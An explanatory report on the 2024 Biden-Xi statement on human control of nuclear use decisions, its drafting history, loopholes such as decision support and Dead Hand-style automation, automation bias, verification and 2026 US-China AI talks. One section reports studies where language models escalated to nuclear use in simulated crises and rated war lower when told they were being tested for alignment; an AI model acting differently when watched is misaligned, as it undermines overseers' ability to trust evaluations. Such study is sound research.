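# The 2024 Biden-Xi Statement on Human Control of Nuclear Weapons

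## What did Biden and Xi agree in 2024, and what led to it?

In the Lima statement, a one-sentence promise made in Peru on 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that human beings, and by implication not artificial intelligence (AI), must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not said so in public before. The promise concerns nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends the order. Armed forces are using AI in more of their work. Many governments and experts fear that its spread into nuclear operations will make miscalculation more likely, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026.

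### One sentence, several versions

The two presidents met for about 90 minutes on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It was their last meeting before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. They talked about Taiwan, Russia's war in Ukraine, North Korean troops, cyberattacks, narcotics and US export controls on advanced chips. AI took up one paragraph of the readout the US published afterwards. A readout is one government's summary of a meeting, and the other side need not have approved it.

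In that paragraph the White House reported that Biden and Xi had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence does not mention AI, and its link to AI comes from the context. The sentence before it deals with AI risk, AI safety and international cooperation on AI, and the sentence after it calls for prudence in developing AI for military use. Taken alone, the words would apply to any machine, including a simple automatic trigger without AI.

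The Chinese readout covers the subject more briefly. In the original Chinese, reported by Han and Yang for the state news agency Xinhua, one long sentence covers AI governance, the two countries' support for each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations, the need for cooperation and, in its last clause, the nuclear promise. That clause, 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, means roughly "human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons should be maintained". The grammar also allows a slightly different reading, in which the two sides uphold a decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons. The English version, which appears beside the US text in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, removes this ambiguity. It gives the nuclear promise its own sentence and uses "stressed" where the US text has "affirmed".

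The Chinese readout's omissions matter more than the choice of verb. It doesn't mention the risks of AI systems, AI safety or military AI. All three appear in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a longer account that a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued on 17 November. Its AI paragraph follows the American one almost phrase by phrase, which suggests that officials had agreed on the wording beforehand. It is unclear why Beijing kept the nuclear promise in its main text and moved the rest to a secondary one. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a two-sentence news item on the Chinese government's website, made the nuclear promise more explicit with the phrase "human control, instead of AI".

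### What kind of promise it is

The Lima statement is a political commitment between the two governments and is not legally binding. They signed no common text, did not define "human control" or "decision", and made no provision for verifying each other's compliance. More than a year and a half later, the Arms Control Association still found no agreed definitions or guidelines for the use of AI in nuclear operations.

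On the day of the meeting, a reporter asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, how imminent the threat was. Sullivan answered that he did not think anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, according to the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He was worried about a "long-term strategic risk" that two countries with significant nuclear forces and significant AI capability might be unable to agree on anything in either field. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and human control over nuclear use was a straightforward proposition to start with. On this account, reaching an agreement mattered more than any behaviour the agreement would stop.

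Sullivan also distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them, from nuclear risk reduction, which he described as practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. He put the Lima statement under risk reduction. He did not predict further steps, and when a reporter asked whether the incoming Trump administration had given any assurance that it would continue the agreement, he replied, "No, obviously not." Although Sullivan was presenting his own administration's work, his claims for it were modest.

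### The American position before Lima

The United States had made this promise before. In June 2022 Britain pledged in a defence AI strategy to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. The following month France, Britain and the United States promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, and described this as long-standing policy. They did so in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In October the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the main public statement of US nuclear policy, repeated the commitment to keep a human "in the loop", a phrase that has since become standard. It means that a system cannot act until a person has decided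 that it should.

These texts go further than the Lima statement, which covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. They cover the actions that inform a president's decision and the actions that carry it out.

Washington then tried to spread the norm. In February 2023 the State Department launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI, a set of voluntary principles open to other states. The first version included the nuclear commitment, but the United States had removed it by November. Bonnie Jenkins, the department's senior arms control official, said that many governments had welcomed the commitment but that the subject needed "much more discussion", and that her side had taken it out so that it would not become an obstacle. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) reported her explanation and said that 45 other countries had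 joined the declaration by then, though China had not.

Sullivan had meanwhile set a more ambitious goal in a June 2023 speech, covered in Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. He said the White House would seek a global accord under which AI could never authorize nuclear use without a human in the decision loop.

### Woodside, November 2023

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. A few days earlier, the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, had raised expectations. *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones and in the control of nuclear warheads.

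Close observers of the relationship were doubtful. In *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, the China analyst Bishop (2023) wrote that he "would be shocked if they go so far as a pledge". He had heard that a working group on AI was more likely, and that Beijing also wanted to use it to complain about US technology controls. The US ambassador to APEC, Matt Murray, told reporters before the summit that he did not expect an agreement on AI.

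The doubters were right. After the meeting, Biden announced that the two countries would "get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues" in AI. Breaking Defense noted that neither his remarks nor the White House readout tied AI to nuclear weapons. A year later in Lima, when a reporter pressed Sullivan on whether China's position had changed, he said only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

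The newspaper's sources may still have been describing something real. Sullivan wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (January 2026) that the Lima sentence took more than a year to negotiate. The negotiation would therefore have begun around the time of the Woodside summit or earlier.

### Geneva and the rest of 2024

The request to Beijing became public on 2 May 2024, when Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the State Department, told an online briefing that the United States, Britain and France had all promised that only humans would decide on nuclear use. "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI," he said, according to Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons*. He invited China and Russia to make a similar statement. The Edge Malaysia reported that he said it would be very welcome in a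 "P5 context", meaning among the five nuclear-armed permanent members of the UN Security Council.

Twelve days later, on 14 May, the AI talks promised at Woodside took place in Geneva. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese side. His delegation included officials from the ministries of science and of industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry or armed forces.

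The two sides wanted different things from the meeting. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) emphasizes safe, secure and trustworthy AI and keeping lines of communication open. The American delegation also raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". According to the Chinese account, translated by Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation argued for the United Nations as the main forum for governing AI and objected sternly to US restrictions on China's AI sector. The two governments agreed that AI brings both opportunities and risks and, according to the Chinese account, recommitted to what their leaders had agreed at Woodside. Neither published account mentions nuclear weapons. Sullivan later conceded that the session produced no significant results, though he said the participants identified critical areas of risk that needed more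 work.

Paul Scharre, a military AI expert at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, observed at the time that the United States had promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear use, but China's military had not (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). He said strict human control over nuclear weapons "seems a low bar to clear".

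Talks on nuclear weapons themselves were going badly. Kimball and Giacomo's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* describes a rare round of arms control consultations between American and Chinese officials in Washington in November 2023, and the State Department's continuing efforts in April 2024 to start regular discussions of nuclear risk. On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry announced that it was suspending talks about holding another round because of US arms sales to Taiwan.

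The two countries cooperated more easily on AI at the United Nations, perhaps because the resolutions they supported there covered only civilian AI. In March 2024 China joined more than 120 countries in co-sponsoring a non-binding General Assembly resolution on AI drafted by the United States, the first of its kind, the South China Morning Post (2024) reported. In July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. In Lima the two governments cited this mutual support and the Geneva dialogue as the groundwork for their announcement.

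Biden and Xi made the nuclear promise when Beijing had suspended arms control talks but was still discussing AI. In both readouts, the promise appears with the points on AI rather than those on military contacts, which come shortly before. This placement is consistent with the idea that China found the promise easier to accept as AI policy than as arms control, although no official on either side has said so.

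In September 2024, before the Lima meeting, a conference in Seoul on responsible military AI produced a "Blueprint for Action", which repeated the broad Western formula on human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it, but China did not.

Then, on 24 October, Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI and a framework of rules for government agencies. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) explains that the framework sorts uses of AI into categories. For high-impact uses, agencies must follow minimum risk-management practices or seek a yearly waiver. No waiver is available for prohibited uses, which include using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Three weeks before Lima, the US executive branch had therefore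 already adopted a stricter rule than the sentence Biden affirmed there, so he conceded nothing new and any change in position was China's.

### Why China refused, and why it then agreed

China's actions are well documented, but little is on record about its reasons. It did not join the American declaration of 2023 or the Seoul blueprint of 2024, made no matching promise when Dean asked for one in May, and affirmed the Lima statement in November. Neither the Chinese readout nor the spokesperson's longer account contains a reason for the promise. When a reporter in Lima asked how Beijing had come to agree, Sullivan said "I can't speak to their decision-making" and referred the reporter to the Chinese government.

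The best evidence on the earlier refusals is Sullivan's 2026 essay, since he took part in the diplomacy, though it gives an American view of Chinese motives. He wrote that the Chinese are inherently sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. A bilateral understanding with Washington would therefore create a visible difference between Beijing's position and Moscow's.

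Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave Breaking Defense a different explanation in 2023. He said China's diplomacy aimed to counter American efforts to set the standards for AI, especially military AI, and that Beijing often declined to endorse "responsible" practices because it saw responsibility as a politically charged idea with no objective meaning. Consistent with his account, the line calling for a responsible approach to military AI is among those missing from China's main readout of the Lima meeting, and it appears only in the spokesperson's version.

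China's reasons for later agreeing can only be inferred. Xi's biographer Michael Sheridan argued in CEPA's *China, the US and Averting Nuclear Götterdämmerung* that Russia's casual talk of using tactical nuclear weapons and its loosening of nuclear doctrine had unsettled the Chinese leadership. He noted that Xi had responded when Biden asked him in late 2022 to warn Vladimir Putin against using such a weapon in Ukraine. Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* also linked the nuclear sentence to Russian threats. The argument is plausible, but Sheridan's evidence concerns nuclear threats, not AI. Alarm dating from 2022 also cannot by itself explain why China withheld the promise in 2023 and gave it in 2024.

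China may also have changed its position less than the question put to Sullivan implied, since the text it accepted in November was not the one it had turned down in September. The texts it had declined were multilateral documents that the United States had drafted or backed, and the September text, the Seoul blueprint, extended human control to every action critical to informing a nuclear decision. In Lima, Xi affirmed a shorter sentence in a meeting between equals, and his government published it in its own words. Whether the narrower wording or the setting made the difference is a guess.

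## What does human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons rule out?

Read literally, the Lima statement rules out only a machine deciding to use a nuclear weapon. It does not cover the warning, analysis and planning that come before the decision, which make up most of the nuclear command and control system. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) describes the leader's order as the intended end point of a long process that depends on many linked systems. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 of them.

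### From detection to launch

The table follows a crisis from the first sensor reading to the launch.

| Step | What people do now | What AI could do | Does the Lima statement forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Watch satellites and radars for launches | Pick missile signatures out of background noise | No |
| Assessment | Judge whether a signal is an attack, by whom and on what | Combine sensor data, classify the signal, estimate a probability | No |
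| Advice | Brief the leader and present options | Draft and rank options, predict the enemy's response | No |
| Decision | Order the use of nuclear weapons, or decline to | Choose in the leader's place | Yes |
| Transmission | Authenticate the order and send it to the forces | Route the message through surviving channels | No, if a person gave the order |
| Launch | Carry out the order | Assign targets, run the launch sequence | Only if the system could fire without a human order |

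Decision support applies to the first three steps. It is software that gathers, filters or interprets information, or proposes options, for a person who decides. The broader promise that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022 covered these steps and the last two.

The Lima statement also doesn't say when the human decision has to take place. During a crisis, a leader could switch on an automatic system set to fire if certain conditions are met. A human would have made a decision, but perhaps days before the launch and without knowing the circumstances at that point. There is no agreed definition of "decision", so the statement doesn't settle whether this would count as human control.

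The Soviet Union built something close to this during the Cold War, a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once somebody had turned it on, the system monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for an active communications link to the leadership. If there was no active link, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker, on the presumption that the leaders were dead.

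Perimeter was therefore only partly automatic. It determined who could decide whether to launch, but left the decision to a person in the bunker. This arrangement would arguably comply with the Lima statement, even though that person might have known little beyond what the sensors detected. Perimeter also did not need anything like modern AI, so a ban on AI in the launch decision would not by itself rule out every dangerous kind of automation.

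### A worked example

Under a policy of launch on warning, a state fires before the incoming missiles land. Shanahan notes that this can leave "mere minutes" for the whole process. Suppose that missiles will land in 30 minutes, and that officers need 8 minutes to detect and assess the launch, 6 to reach the leader and gather the advisers, and 10 to send the order and launch the state's own missiles. The leader then has 6 minutes for the briefing and the decision.

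Within the first minute, an AI system classifies the infrared signals as an attack and displays a confidence of 99%. By the time the leader joins the call, a second system has ranked a dozen responses and displayed the top three, all nuclear strikes. Waiting for radar confirmation came fourth, so it does not appear. The leader asks two questions and picks the first option.

A human made the decision, as the Lima statement requires, but the software had already largely settled that an attack was under way and what the possible responses were. The leader was free to refuse, but had no time to examine the raw data and no way of knowing about the fourth option.

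The 99% may also mean less than it seems to. Suppose the classifier flags 99% of real attacks and wrongly flags only one harmless event in 1,000. If one event in 100,000 is a real attack, 100,000 events will produce about one true alarm and 100 false ones, so each alarm has roughly a 1% chance of being real. If war is so close that one event in 1,000 is an attack, the chance rises to about 50%. The classifier is equally accurate in both cases, but the chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was before any sensor reacted, and estimating that is a political judgement.

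An outsider therefore learns little about a given system from the phrase "human in the loop." *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that such labels do not reflect how military systems behave in practice, and that software that only advises commanders can still shape lethal decisions. It also warns that such models may drift over time in ways their operators cannot detect.

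### What human doubt added in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker outside Moscow that monitored the Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported five incoming American missiles. Tension was high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people. Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. He reported a false alarm instead, and an investigation later confirmed that the satellite system had malfunctioned.

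The magazine Physics Today summarizes the reasons Petrov gave for his doubt. He expected a real American attack to involve enough missiles to cripple the Soviet Union, not five. He also distrusted the satellite system. Ground-based radar, which was more reliable and would have picked up the missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

The calculation above depends on the kind of judgement in the first of these reasons. Petrov had an idea of how a nuclear war would begin, and the warning didn't fit it. Software could do the radar check, however. A well-designed system that combined satellite and radar data might have lowered its estimate of the likelihood of an attack when radar showed no missiles, though a badly designed one might have hidden the disagreement inside a single score.

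The evidence does not establish the popular claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. The encyclopedia entry *Stanislav Petrov* cites a statement from Russia's mission to the United Nations that retaliation requires confirmation from multiple sources, so others might have caught the error after him.

People can also be wrong to distrust a machine. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes, under extreme stress, rejected their combat system's correct identification of Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner and shot it down. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the case as a warning against treating excessive trust in machines as the only danger.

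### How often people defer to a machine

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and it has contributed to military accidents. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles helped to cause two accidents that killed three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), the established practice had been to default to the automated settings.

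Horowitz and Kahn also ran an experiment that gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most participants then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% among those with a moderate background, and fell to 16% among those with the most. A moderate background in AI seems to make people more willing to rely on it.

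Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9%. These percentages include trials in which the AI's advice was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the adjusted estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

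Both groups also failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is harder to interpret because the experiment could not distinguish distrust of the software from participants' confidence in their own first answers.

The results are mildly encouraging about military training, although the study can't show that training caused the difference. But an 8% error rate would be more serious in a nuclear warning centre than in an aircraft quiz. The cadets judged pictures with nothing at stake, and no experiment has tested presidents or their advisers in a nuclear crisis.

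Evidence of automation bias outside the military is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and the evidence was much weaker where experts worked on realistic tasks. Nuclear officers are experts with strong reason to be careful, but they have very little time and almost no experience of real attacks to compare a warning with.

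### What language models advise in simulated crises

Other studies examine the advice itself, rather than the person who receives it, by testing large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

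At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once by deliberate choice and twice because the simulation's random accidents escalated a move that was already extreme.

Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It won 75% of the games with a deadline, but lost to both other models when there was none. Because Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, he could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios. The finding still matters for human control of nuclear weapons because leaders responding to a missile warning also face a deadline.

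A larger and more recent test found less nuclear escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions from eight models. In questions about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and to actually use them in under 2%. Much of the difference between the two studies' results probably comes from their design. Payne's models were trying to win a long contest against an opponent who retaliated, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation.

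Their results on consistency are more troubling for decision support. They asked every question five times, and for escalation questions all five answers matched only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

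Models that show restraint in a test may not show it in use. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a conventional or unspecified "full-scale war". Adding one sentence that told the models they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average rating from about 21 to 7, and every model's score dropped.

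The studies show that a model's advice can depend heavily on the set-up, including details that a leader with six minutes to decide would never see. They do not show how a real command system would behave. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial and writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and they caution that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may act differently from the model alone.

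### Shanahan's wider warning

Jack Shanahan is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who set up Project Maven, the Pentagon's first operational AI programme, and was the first director of its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He calls the consensus behind the Lima statement encouraging, but thinks it distracts from the harder problem that AI may give leaders false confidence in their information.

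He is most concerned about systems outside formal nuclear command. An intelligence sensor, a conventional weapons network or a chatbot that helps a staff officer write an analysis can all affect what a leader eventually hears, and the leader may not know that AI was involved. An error in one model can also spread to others and grow as it spreads. An adversary could plant such errors deliberately, for example with fake audio of a political leader. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, would make the results even harder to predict.

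Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear communications systems or formal decision procedures, but he writes that indirect integration is "all but certain". American plans suggest how it could happen. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy for linking sensors and commanders across the armed forces. AI has a central role in interpreting the data, and one of the strategy's five lines of work is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications.

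AI could also make nuclear war more likely even if it had no role in the command system and humans made every decision. Shanahan argues that if one state used AI to track another's missile submarines and mobile launchers, the second state might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike first.

### Why software is harder to verify than missiles

Verification means checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. For missiles, it has worked well. Under the stronger treaties between Washington and Moscow, each side declared the number, type and location of its weapons, and the other checked by satellite and on-site inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failures in the strongest of these systems, although weaker systems for checking civilian nuclear programmes had missed secret facilities.

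Inspectors could even use physical measurements to resolve hard cases. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of a 1987 treaty that banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what neural networks compute internally, but their methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

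Verifying compliance with the Lima statement poses its own difficulties. An inspector would have to show that the system has no path from a sensor to a launch that bypasses a human decision, and a programmer could add one after the inspector left. The inspection would also expose some of a state's most closely guarded secrets, which an enemy could use to disable its command system. Even with full access to the code, an inspector could not tell whether a leader weighs the software's advice or simply accepts it.

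Baker is more hopeful about some AI agreements, but his proposals concern training large models on thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors can count. They would not help much here, because automating part of a launch decision does not require a large model, as Perimeter showed.

### Does the promise cost anything?

If neither government ever meant to let AI launch its weapons, the Lima statement may not have required either to give anything up. This objection has good support. The United States already had a stricter rule, Sullivan doubted that anyone was about to hand over control, and Shanahan's finding about states' intentions also supports the objection. Shanahan describes automated launch authority as a well-understood risk that is "relatively easy to proscribe".

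The reply is that intentions can change, and that a shared public norm makes it harder for a state to act on the change. Shanahan expects direct integration to become more likely without agreements or norms against it. Schwartz and Horowitz identify a possible motive, which is that a threat to use nuclear weapons often lacks credibility because carrying it out would be ruinous, but a computer would carry it out regardless. They tested the idea on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO not to intervene. All three experiments gave some, though inconsistent, evidence that automated nuclear threats are more credible or effective than those that humans would carry out. Some scholars have already argued that the United States should build its own Dead Hand.

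A public promise could make a difference in this situation. An automated threat only works if the other side knows about it, so a government that wanted the advantage would have to announce the system and openly break its word. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said in some form that humans will stay in control, which would make the breach more conspicuous. Nobody has measured how much this would deter a government in a crisis. Such promises offer much less protection against a secret system, or against decision support that gradually expands without breaking their literal terms.

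## Did the statement outlast Biden and lead to further limits?

The idea behind the Lima statement outlasted Biden, but the two governments have built little on it. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, set up a dialogue on AI, and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. After the third meeting, a member of Trump's cabinet described a much broader promise about military AI, which does not appear in the Chinese readout. Sullivan had presented human control of nuclear weapons as a starting point, but much of what followed began with other issues.

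### US law and the change of president

Congress put a version of the principle into the annual defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which became law on 23 December 2024, five weeks after Lima. The act makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. It therefore covers a later step than the Lima statement, which concerns the decision itself.

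The provision states policy but sets no penalties and lists no forbidden systems. It is still harder to undo than Biden's October 2024 memorandum, because a president cannot cancel a statute by signing an order. Congress had been working on the bill since the spring, so the meeting in Lima probably did not prompt it.

The new administration moved slowly with China. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, and China raised AI as a general area for cooperation. The two sides did not discuss it in depth and no talks followed, according to a 4 May 2026 commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). The commentary urged Trump to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons while in Beijing that month and to have experts from both sides discuss AI in nuclear operations. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) had already proposed that Trump and Xi extend the promise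 to other nuclear powers and have their governments work out how to implement and verify it.

Both commentaries treated the Lima statement as worth confirming, which reflects its uncertain status. Nothing obliged Trump to keep it, and if a new president neither repeats nor withdraws such a promise, the other side has to guess whether it still holds.

### Multilateral texts

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted, by a large majority, a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. None of the United States, Russia and China voted for it, so the agreement in Lima had not led Washington and Beijing to support a wider rule. The vote doesn't show that any of the three had abandoned the principle of human control, because a government can keep it as its own policy and still reject a text that other states drafted.

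Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that both countries declined to join the declaration from a February 2026 conference in A Coruña, Spain. The conference was the third in the series that had led to the Seoul blueprint. China had also declined to endorse that blueprint, but the United States had endorsed it and had launched its own declaration in 2023, so its refusal in A Coruña was a change of course.

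Chinese officials meanwhile called for human control of far more than nuclear weapons. In March 2026 the defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026). He was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so his remark was partly a criticism of Washington. In June China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in Geneva that weapons should remain under human control.

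The two countries' actions were harder to reconcile with such language. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report, cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who in February called the Lima principle an important point of convergence but also saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. In September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one.

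### Beijing in May, Washington in September

Trump and Xi held "constructive exchanges" on AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. Biden and Xi had agreed to much the same thing at Woodside in 2023.

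The new dialogue opened during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations between the two countries, held in the United States in September, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Security officials and diplomats had led the American side in Geneva in 2024, but this time Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent handled the preparations for the incident channel. Trade negotiators from the two countries meet often, so it is convenient to add a new subject to their talks, but they are not the obvious people to discuss missile warning.

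Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced afterwards that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and had agreed to create a channel for "SI incidents". Super intelligence is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical sentences published by the Chinese government, with "AI" in place of "SI".

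The White House said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) does not use it. One government's account of what the other has accepted can therefore be wrong, or at least premature, even on something as simple as a name.

The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication between their armed forces. China's foreign ministry announced the agreement in a one-page statement with few details, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, thought the emphasis on military dialogue and working-level contact might make relations more stable than personal diplomacy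 between the presidents could.

None of this forbids any use of AI, and Trump showed little interest in rules that would. Before the talks on 24 September, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described this as a sign that he would maintain his long-standing opposition to guardrails. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI development under human control.

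Xi sounded more willing to accept limits, but he named none. He also had a self-interested reason to favor them, since restraint on AI development would hold back the country in the lead more than the one trying to catch up. Trump objected to rules that might slow American companies. A rule about who may launch a weapon would hardly slow them, so he could oppose guardrails without opposing limits on military use.

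### What an incident channel could do

The planned channel is a confidence-building measure, a modest step that lowers the risk of misreading the other side. A scenario from Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, shows how it might help. One country's defensive AI detects suspicious activity on a network and responds automatically. The other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone works out what happened. Through the channel, the first government could tell the second that the operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

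However, a call helps only if someone answers it in time, and an exchange between two automated systems could be over in minutes. Carla Freeman of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies points out that Chinese officials refused to take American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days.

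The other government also has to believe the caller. An assurance that an attack was accidental proves little by itself, because a government that had ordered the attack deliberately would have strong reason to say the same thing. The two governments have also left practical questions open. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

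### Proposals to make human control concrete

About two weeks before the Washington summit, Jiang and Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, proposed limits on military AI in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and the Tsinghua centre have run since 2019. The dialogue's work helps inform official talks.

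Sisson proposed that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications, or on its strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might be unable to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

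Jiang proposed explicit red lines, uses of AI that the two countries would forbid whatever their benefits. These would bar AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also proposed protections for critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare, and a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. He asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because otherwise the two countries could use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

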